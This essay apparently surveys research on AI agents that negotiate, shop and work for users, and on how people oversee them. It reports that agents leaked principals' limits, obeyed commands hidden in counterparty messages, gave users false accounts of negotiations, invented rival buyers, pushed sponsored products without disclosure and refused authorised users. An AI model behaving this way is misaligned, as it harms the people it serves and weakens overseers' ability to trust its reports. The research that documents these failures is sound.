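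They tried two remedies. The first was a set of seven rules in the agent's instructions. One rule tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency may be a tactic. Another tells it to decline in general terms, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history to hide. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the counterparty. In 12 situations designed to provoke this mistake, agents wrongly refused the principal nine times. The second remedy, labelling each message to show whom the agent was addressing, reduced that to three.

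The second remedy was to train small models to imitate larger ones that had the rules. One small model's failures fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 according to the main judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 according to another.

Neither remedy produced an agent that both rarely leaked and rarely refused. Reducing one fault generally worsened the other, and this held across five variations on the training, including one with about four times as much data. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural. They compare it with Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.7, whose training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8, which didn't have that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

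Five failed attempts don't prove that every method would fail, and a better starting model may avoid the problem. DeepSeek-v3.1 failed in 12.3% of cases overall, compared with 19.5% for the Claude Sonnet model that Li and Shi use to help define the limit. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as agents that act for a user through a platform with other aims. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive. Pestering a user differs from refusing one, but the result suggests that loyalty doesn't always have to reduce convenience.

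### Deals that breach a duty

In PrincipalBench, a leak may not harm the principal, because the model that plays the buyer may not take advantage of it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) scripts the other side so that leaks do harm the principal. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Once an agent reveals the least its principal would accept, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that and never improves the offer.

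In one run, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the company paid at least $145, which was the customer's private limit. The company paid $145. A test that checked only whether the two sides reached a deal would score this as a success.

Liu turned five duties from American agency law into checks that a program can run on the record of each negotiation, so the main results don't rely on a model as judge. A result counts as faithful if the agent doesn't breach its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality, and either reaches a deal within its principal's limit or walks away when no such deal exists. Liu scores candour and diligence separately.

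Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program reached 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. The models made 13,755 deals, and 48% of them breached at least one of the three duties. For the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the figure was 18%. The number of deals a model closed is useful for comparing models, because those that closed more were generally more faithful. But a principal can't use it to judge whether the agent behaved properly in any particular deal.

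Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than that limit. To measure how much this hurts the principal, Liu took two models' opening messages and added one sentence that revealed the limit. On a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best a faithful agent could get, the added sentence lowered the result by about 0.3 in cases where the models still reached a deal and would otherwise have kept the limit secret. This is a worst-case estimate, because current models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

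False deadlines and invented company policies had almost no effect on how often agents breached a duty, but commands hidden in the counterparty's messages raised the rate by 16 percentage points. When one message demanded details for a "compliance check", an agent supplied its principal's passport number and home address. Agents could also be too passive. When a company refused to change its position, they escalated the matter only 56% of the time, although they always had the option.

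Liu tested Li and Shi's seven rules on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. With the rules, the model breached fewer duties, but the share of scenarios that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points. This supports Li and Shi's finding that instructions to be guarded can make an agent less useful.

None of Liu's models had more than 120 billion parameters, and most ran with reasoning switched off, so the best commercial models may do much better. However, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found a similar weakness in agents built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents almost always completed scheduling and shopping tasks, but often got users a worse result than they could have. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes such results to habits that suit a chat assistant, including disclosing information early, accommodating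 the other person and preferring to agree.

### When the user stays involved

In most of these tests, the agent gets a briefing and then works alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied what changes when the user stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some negotiations, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who could give advice, answer the agent's questions and approve or reject the final deal. The user couldn't see the two agents' messages to each other.

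| User's involvement | Payout compared with no user | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Opening discussion only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Involved throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Agents with an involved user generally opened with bolder offers and made smaller concessions. In games about a single price, the extra money they won came from the other side. Agents also overstated what their users had asked for. One user described a figure as a target and "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". Such exaggeration appeared in 17% of runs with a user and 3% of runs without one.

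In 13% of runs, agents gave their own users a false or incomplete account of the negotiation. One urged its user to accept, saying the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another announced a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and blamed "the system". The user's approval of the final deal is a much weaker safeguard if the agent's summary is wrong.

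Misconduct towards counterparties, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing a rival buyer, rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. Neither this misconduct nor misleading the user earned the agents more money, so these behaviours look like errors rather than tough bargaining.

An agent working alone has nobody to mislead, so there is no baseline for the 14.3%. The comparison also changes both whether the agent has a user and how it learns the user's preferences. An agent working alone finds them in its instructions, while an agent with a user has to ask. The choice of judge could matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the transcripts, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that model judges are known to favour their own output. The two GPT models misled or pressured their users in 1.6% and 3.4% of runs,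 compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But favouritism can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Flash also had a low rate, at 5.1%.

### One agent for several people

A shared agent has to keep track of who said what, who may know what and whose wishes count. Yang and colleagues, who describe the choice such an agent faces as a weighted sum, built Muses-Bench to test 26 models on three tasks.

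In the first test, the agent receives conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The agent has to choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. In the second, it has to protect confidential information, such as a salary database, from people who aren't entitled to it while serving those who are. Some users claim false authority or put pressure on the agent. In the third, the agent schedules a meeting and may have to ask people when they are available.

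| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right instructions | 89.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 89.3 |
| Privacy | 98.1 | 91.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Serving authorised users | 92.9 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 60.4 |
| Scheduling a valid meeting | 80.1 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 68.5 |

These four models had the highest averages. The 26 models tested don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do.

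GPT-5.6-Sol almost never disclosed information to the wrong person, but it often withheld information from people entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well at both protecting and sharing information, which suggests that an agent does not have to sacrifice one for the other.

How much caution a model shows can depend on who else is in the conversation. Yang and colleagues reran some privacy tests with only one person speaking to the agent at a time. GPT-5.2's score for serving authorised users rose from 60 to nearly 100, but it leaked confidential details in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, compared with none when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better with one person than with several. Long conversations are also risky. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test could make a shared agent look safer than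 it is.

Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflict, but their controls suggest that some of these tasks were harder even without it. When GPT-5.2 received the same requests from one user at a time, it scored 86.4% on those from groups that agreed and 77.7% on those from groups that conflicted, which is most of the gap it had shown with all users present. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the gap disappeared when each user was alone, so conflict probably did cause its drop.

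Scheduling was the hardest task even for GLM-5.3, which failed in about one case in five. In a follow-up with four older models, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everybody and the people and calendars stayed the same. Keeping track of several people seems to be harder for these models than finding a time when everyone is free.

The simulated people also affect the scores. With the same agents, replacing the model that played the meeting participants with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Real colleagues, who forget appointments and answer late, could lower it further. Human judges mostly rated a sample of 60 privacy and scheduling cases as plausible, but nobody compared the simulated replies with those of real teams.

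Muses-Bench also makes an assumption about whose wishes should count. In the first task, the right instructions are those that fit the organisation's goals and come from the most senior person. Yang and colleagues call this order "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that relying on seniority could entrench inequalities of power. In one variation, they gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while three other models scored about the same as before. A high score therefore shows that an agent can apply a given ranking, but is little evidence of how it would treat Ana and Ben, who run their market stall as equals.

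### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Harness-MU, the software by Fan and colleagues that gives each user a separate worker, uses programs instead of the language model to decide what each person may see. One program looks up each person's permissions before the model writes anything. Another searches every reply for restricted words and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any.

Fan and colleagues tested it on the first two Muses-Bench tasks with four models. All four reached 100% on privacy. Scores for serving authorised users also improved, from 60% to 99% for the DeepSeek model and from 26% to 59% for the GPT model. When users' instructions conflicted, the GPT model's accuracy rose from 31% to 78%.

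The perfect privacy score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counts a leak when a reply contains a restricted string of text, and the software blocks replies that contain those same strings. An agent could describe a salary as "just under ninety thousand" and pass both the software's check and the test. To check whether a reply follows instructions, the software uses the same kind of program that produces the instruction score, then reports any missed requirements to the model.

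Those second chances explain only part of the improvement. When users' instructions were compatible, the GPT model's accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. Separate workers and the rest of the system raised it to 83%, and the corrections added the last 8 points. Giving each person a separate conversation seems to help a weak model considerably. In Yang and colleagues' tests, removing junior people's requests before they reached the model raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15 points but may have lowered Qwen3-30B's by about 5, perhaps because the discarded messages contained useful context.

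Fan and colleagues didn't try the scheduling task, where workers would have to share information to find a time. Liu's results show the same strength and weakness in software for agents that represent someone. A program that blocked binding steps without permission prevented nearly all unauthorised deals, but did nothing to stop the agent from revealing secrets in its messages. Programs are good at enforcing permissions that someone can write down exactly, but it is much harder to list hints, such as one that the seller is in a hurry.

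### Favouring the provider's partners

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran the tests of sponsored products that Cheong and colleagues cite. They asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. In its instructions, the provider encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid it a commission, but left the choice open. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

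Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This difference gives poorer users some protection, but it also means that an agent may use what it knows about its principal to decide how much that person can afford to lose.

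Recommending the sponsored flight less often didn't make a model more open about sponsorship. In a test of disclosure, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to mention that a recommendation was sponsored, and GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time.

These results show how models respond to a provider's encouragement, not what they would favour without it, and the response depends on the form of the encouragement. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade praised sponsored books lavishly and added warnings about the others, while models without that aim described both kinds of book in much the same way. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which this kind of persuasion led far more people to choose sponsored eBooks than ordinary search placement did.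 Yet the people it persuaded weren't clearly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so a successful sales pitch doesn't always leave the buyer worse off.

Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments by Wu and colleagues on twelve models. A request of about thirty tokens, roughly one or two sentences, removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve. It didn't solve the problem of models recommending harmful products, such as the predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended 71% of the time in the original tests. The defence also depends on users suspecting a conflict of interest.

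Providers say they handle advertising more openly than the tests assume. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found from official documents that assistants generally put ads in separate, labelled units. ChatGPT's ads, for instance, can appear below its answers. Outsiders have done little to check what happens in practice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping advice sends the researchers' own questions directly to models rather than through the apps consumers see. Labels also work best when a person reads the answer before buying. If an agent chooses and pays for a flight, its user may never see a label.

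## Market trials in which some people have better agents

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what the agents traded and what happened when the company secretly gave some people weaker agents than others. Researchers had already studied unequal agents in simulations, but in this trial the goods belonged to real people who wanted to sell them.

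### How Project Deal worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents, which then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout.

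Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants rated the results of all four markets before learning that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. They then exchanged the goods traded in that market.

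The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | Estimate | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells, in percentage points | +6.6 | 0.057 |
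| Price received for an item when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for an item when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large given a median price of $12 and an average of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so at these rates using Haiku instead of Opus for every deal would have cost them about $14. The true effect may be smaller, because Opus may have picked more promising deals as well as bargained better.

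Whatever one side gains on price, the other side loses. When both agents are Haiku, upgrading only the seller's to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and upgrading only the buyer's lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects add up, upgrading both would raise the price by 23 cents. Each person therefore has a reason to pay for a better agent, but if everyone does, prices hardly change. Better agents could still help everyone by finding more trades, although the real market, where everyone used Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the average of 196 across the four markets.

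The trial is weak evidence about less friendly markets. The participants worked for a company that makes AI, and they traded with colleagues for small sums. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", and a car dealer would be unlikely to give an agent that goal. Participants had no repeat dealings, so they could not build a reputation or change agents after poor results. The real market used only Opus, so no participant had to honor a deal made by Haiku. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the stronger one pays for itself.

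### Why people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 can also come from unfair deals that cancel out. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, someone whose agent paid too much for a lamp and sold a bike for too little could give ratings that average exactly 4.

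A better scale wouldn't solve the problem, because a person judging one deal sees only one price. Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 can ask whether that is a reasonable price, and it probably is. To notice the loss, they would have to compare the $38 with the $65 that another agent got for the bike, but that sale happened in a different market.

Participants saw their results from all four markets, but not which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a real preference. With 28 people, the usual test for statistical significance would require at least 20 on one side. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as in this group, a sample this small would reach 20 only about one time in six. The trial therefore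 can't show that people fail to notice the gap between the models when they can compare whole sets of results. The sets also contained different objects, and getting a book they wanted may have mattered more to people than saving a few dollars.

To notice the gap reliably, a participant would need to compare what each model got for many of the same items. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets with Opus as the seller's agent in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average, but the reported *p*-value implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. With that much variation, someone would have to sell about 25 items once through each model to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

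People might not be able to judge a deal well by reading the agents' messages. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 simulated pairs of agents negotiated over several issues in conversations that looked competent, and 96% reached agreement. Yet only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-optimal. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 77% of deals didn't include it.

A marketplace handles thousands of sales, so it could easily show users what similar items sold for and how their agent's results compare with those of other agents. A provider could do the same, but it would have more reason to publish figures that help sell its expensive version than ones showing that its cheaper version does poorly.

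### Whether the more capable model always wins

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and the buyer's agent had a budget. Weaker models received 7% to 14% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, and paid 1% to 2% more when buying from it.

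In Project Deal, by contrast, a weaker agent cost both sides about the same, 12% of the average price for buyers and 13% for sellers. Buyers may have lost so little in the simulation because both agents knew the retail price. Two strong agents settled about 6% below retail on average, so even a buyer who got no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more than that settlement price. Project Deal included items with no published retail price, such as a broken folding bike.

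Agents also sometimes exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model, did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These breaches were worst when the budget was low, so a cheap agent could do the most damage to someone with little money to spare. When the budget was generous, agents tended to accept any price within it and got smaller discounts. The weakest of these models, such as GPT-3.5, are now long out of date, so today's cheap agents may make fewer such mistakes.

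Liang and Xu (2026) qualify Anthropic's result in a follow-up study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same provider, the more capable one got more. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 won 37.9% of the available gain as a buyer and the smaller GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across providers. When selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the gain, while Google's best model kept 48%.

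More capable models were better at avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Someone choosing an agent could therefore use its general capability to judge whether it will accept a money-losing deal, but not to predict which side will gain more from a profitable one.

A provider's higher-tier model doesn't always earn more than its lower-tier one. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where models ran simulated coffee businesses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned roughly three times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Much of Sonnet's lead came from paying farmers about $4 a kilo when other models paid $5 to $7. As in Project Deal, the better bargainer gained largely at the other side's expense.

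### Whether instructions matter

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to drive a hard bargain. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on selling prices, what buyers paid, or how often items sold. The company concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than these instructions.

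The data do not fully support that conclusion. Anthropic assigned models at random and compared each person with themselves. But people chose their own bargaining style, so the company had to compare different people to measure its effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more per item. The *p*-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from Opus.

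Hard bargaining may also get better terms in some deals but lose others. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that, in a contest with more than 120,000 negotiations between agents, warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Project Deal shows no sign that aggressive sellers lost deals, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

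*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found that instructions mattered a great deal. Each participant wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota, and could test them in both roles as often as they liked. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bigger bonus if their agents won a larger share. Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain differences in the results.

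The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the text explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". If people differ in this ability, giving everyone the same agent would not give them equal results.

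They also report that better models made "not much of a difference", which appears to contradict Project Deal. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Everyone selling the Toyota knew roughly what it was worth, whereas Anthropic's agents had to price unfamiliar objects. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

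The interviews may also explain why instructions seemed to matter less at Anthropic. Participants answered Claude's questions instead of writing a negotiating strategy themselves, so someone who was bad at writing instructions was at less of a disadvantage. Other providers could use interviews to help less fluent users. The questions would need to cover patience as well as toughness, because in Liang and Xu's simulations, how patient each side was told to be explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how agents divided the gain.

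### Finding a seller

Agents also have to find sellers and decide when to stop looking. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. If the order met every requirement, the customer gained the order's value minus the price. Otherwise, the customer lost the whole price.

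When the system gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Models differed greatly in how easily businesses could fool them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, while businesses that hid commands in their descriptions often received all the payments from GPT-4o and some smaller models. A user with a weak agent could therefore lose far more than the few dollars lost to a worse price. But even the models that resisted manipulation were strongly biased towards the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In some tests, Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

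The simulation used 2025 models, and all the customers in a given market used the same one, so it compares whole markets rather than customers with unequal agents in the same market. If the bias towards first offers persists in newer models, though, paying for a better agent won't remove it, and businesses will compete to answer quickly instead of offering better prices. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for applying established market rules to agents, including auctions that process orders in batches.

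### Whether unequal agents widen inequality

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways people can be unequal: whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act in their owners' place and compete directly with one another. For example, one person's better bargaining agent can make a neighbour poorer. Someone who can afford to run fifty agents can also search for a flat in fifty places at once.

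The cost of a better agent could reinforce existing gaps. Suppose a better agent costs $240 a year more than a basic one and saves its user 12% on everything with a negotiable price, as Opus did for buyers in Project Deal. It pays for itself once someone spends more than $2,000 a year on those purchases. If it saves only 2%, about what the weaker buyers lost in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, the threshold is $12,000. In both cases, the better agent benefits the people who already spend the most.

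Many people now have nobody to bargain for them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* predicts that agents will make it worthwhile to compare insurance policies, find contractors or negotiate a lease, which people often avoid because of the effort. An agent wouldn't need exceptional skill to help. When Tsai, Thain and colleagues (2025) had 216 people and several language models play the same bargaining games, the people and the models achieved similar total gains. Someone who hates haggling and always pays the asking price would gain the most from an agent of ordinary ability.

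Cheap agents could also catch up with expensive ones. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a fairly small model trained specifically to sell captured 49% of the available gain, compared with about 35% for two models more than thirty times its size. But businesses have the most sales data and the most reason to train such a model, so shoppers may face one before they have their own.

Both arguments can be right about the same market. Suppose a shop lists a television at 400 pounds, a basic agent gets 20 pounds off, and a better agent gets 40 pounds off. Once most customers bargain, the shop might raise its list price by 30 pounds to make up for the discounts.

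| Price paid, in pounds | Before anyone has an agent | With agents | After the list price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with no agent | 400 | 400 | 430 |
| Buyer with a basic agent | 400 | 380 | 410 |
| Buyer with a better agent | 400 | 360 | 390 |

At first, agents help everyone who has one. After the list price rises, a user with a basic agent pays more than before agents arrived, but still 20 pounds less than someone with no agent, who is worst off.

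The arguments lead to different predictions about the spread of prices. If better agents widen inequality, the prices people pay for the same product should move further apart as agents take over the bargaining, and the people with the most expensive agents should pay least. If cheap agents mainly help bad bargainers, prices should move closer together, and people who used to pay the asking price should gain most.

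So far the evidence is mixed. The wide spread of results in the Toyota experiment counts against the second prediction, but everyone in that experiment had to bargain, so it left out the people who would otherwise have paid the asking price. Project Deal had no market where people haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether Haiku's users did worse than they would have done alone. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, wealth was more equal when agents could trade tasks, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, compared with 0.42 without trade (0 means everyone has the same wealth). But the wealth belonged to the agents, and nobody had paid for a better one. The reply also has to account for people's tendency to offer worse terms when they know they are dealing with an AI.

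*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also suggests that agents could reduce the power online platforms now have over their users, which might offset some of the new inequality. Based on Project Deal's figures, matching agents by ability would work well, since two Haiku agents should settle within 23 cents of the price two Opus agents would reach. Matching would do less for a tenant whose landlord has the better agent, because the tenant can't renew the lease with anyone else.

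## What users of deployed agents do and report

Most people tell pollsters that an agent should check with them before it does anything important. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code's usage records show that many people turn these requests off when they keep coming.

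### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after each user message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

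Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from inspecting each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Stepping in is a weaker safeguard when an action can't be undone, because the user may notice too late. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

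The figures may overstate how much individuals change. Someone who distrusted Claude Code from the start would probably never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group should contain a larger share of people who trusted it early. Anthropic also notes that some users may just have taken a while to change the default settings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August people were approving 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and a quarter of sessions began with the prompts switched off. But people rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Most permission prompts concern steps that the user has already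 left to the agent.

Independent records show that approvals and interruptions miss most of the ways people correct an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work in another 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than the developers interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found the reverse. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain part of the difference.

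*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to show that people now hand over much more work to Codex, the company's coding agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that a language model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point, which is more than anyone can watch closely. About two-thirds of users outside the company, however, never ran more than one at a time.

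OpenAI has also seen people work around permission prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of users inside the company let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost any Python program.

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the underlying data, so outsiders can't check these figures or analyze the data in other ways. The records also come mostly from programming, where people can test the agent's work and often restore an earlier version. Someone whose agent sends emails or buys televisions has fewer chances to catch a mistake, and might supervise the agent differently.

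### Earned trust or fatigue

Anthropic has explained the same behaviour in two ways. In February, it said the gradual rise in automatic approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". In August, it argued that many people were approving prompts by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people reject dangerous prompts, which is what matters. If one prompt in a hundred asks for something dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all prompts.

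Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught six that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

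The decline over a session looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read them least. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its checker.

If real users do this badly, they could reasonably switch the prompts off even if they didn't trust the agent at all. In the earlier example, where an error cost 300 pounds, a 2-pound check that caught 13.6% of errors would save 2.04 pounds on average, barely more than it costs. If it caught only 5% of errors, it would save 75 pence.

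*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate was 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

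Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than earned trust, because people who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code as closely. But comments usually point out problems, so better code would also attract fewer of them, and the researchers did not measure whether the code had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approval rises with a reviewer's experience. In its data, half of the comments have 11 words or fewer, which limits what many measures of their wording can show.

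Earned trust and fatigue lead to different predictions, which better records could test.

| What to measure | If people have learned when to trust the agent | If people are tired of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults in work they approved | No more common than before | More common |
| Dangerous actions planted among real ones | They catch as many as before | They catch fewer, especially after many prompts |
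| Where they stop checking | On tasks the agent does well | On everything |
| After the agent makes a bad mistake | They check that kind of task more closely | Little changes |

Some evidence suggests that users' trust in agents is earned. Anthropic found that each message from a user who seemed expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with at least intermediate users ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The users who delegated most were therefore among those who got the best results. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

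Fatigue and earned trust probably explain different decisions. A user who approves the sixtieth prompt in a session seems to be doing so out of fatigue. Trust seems the better explanation when a user gives an agent a larger task after it has done several smaller ones well.

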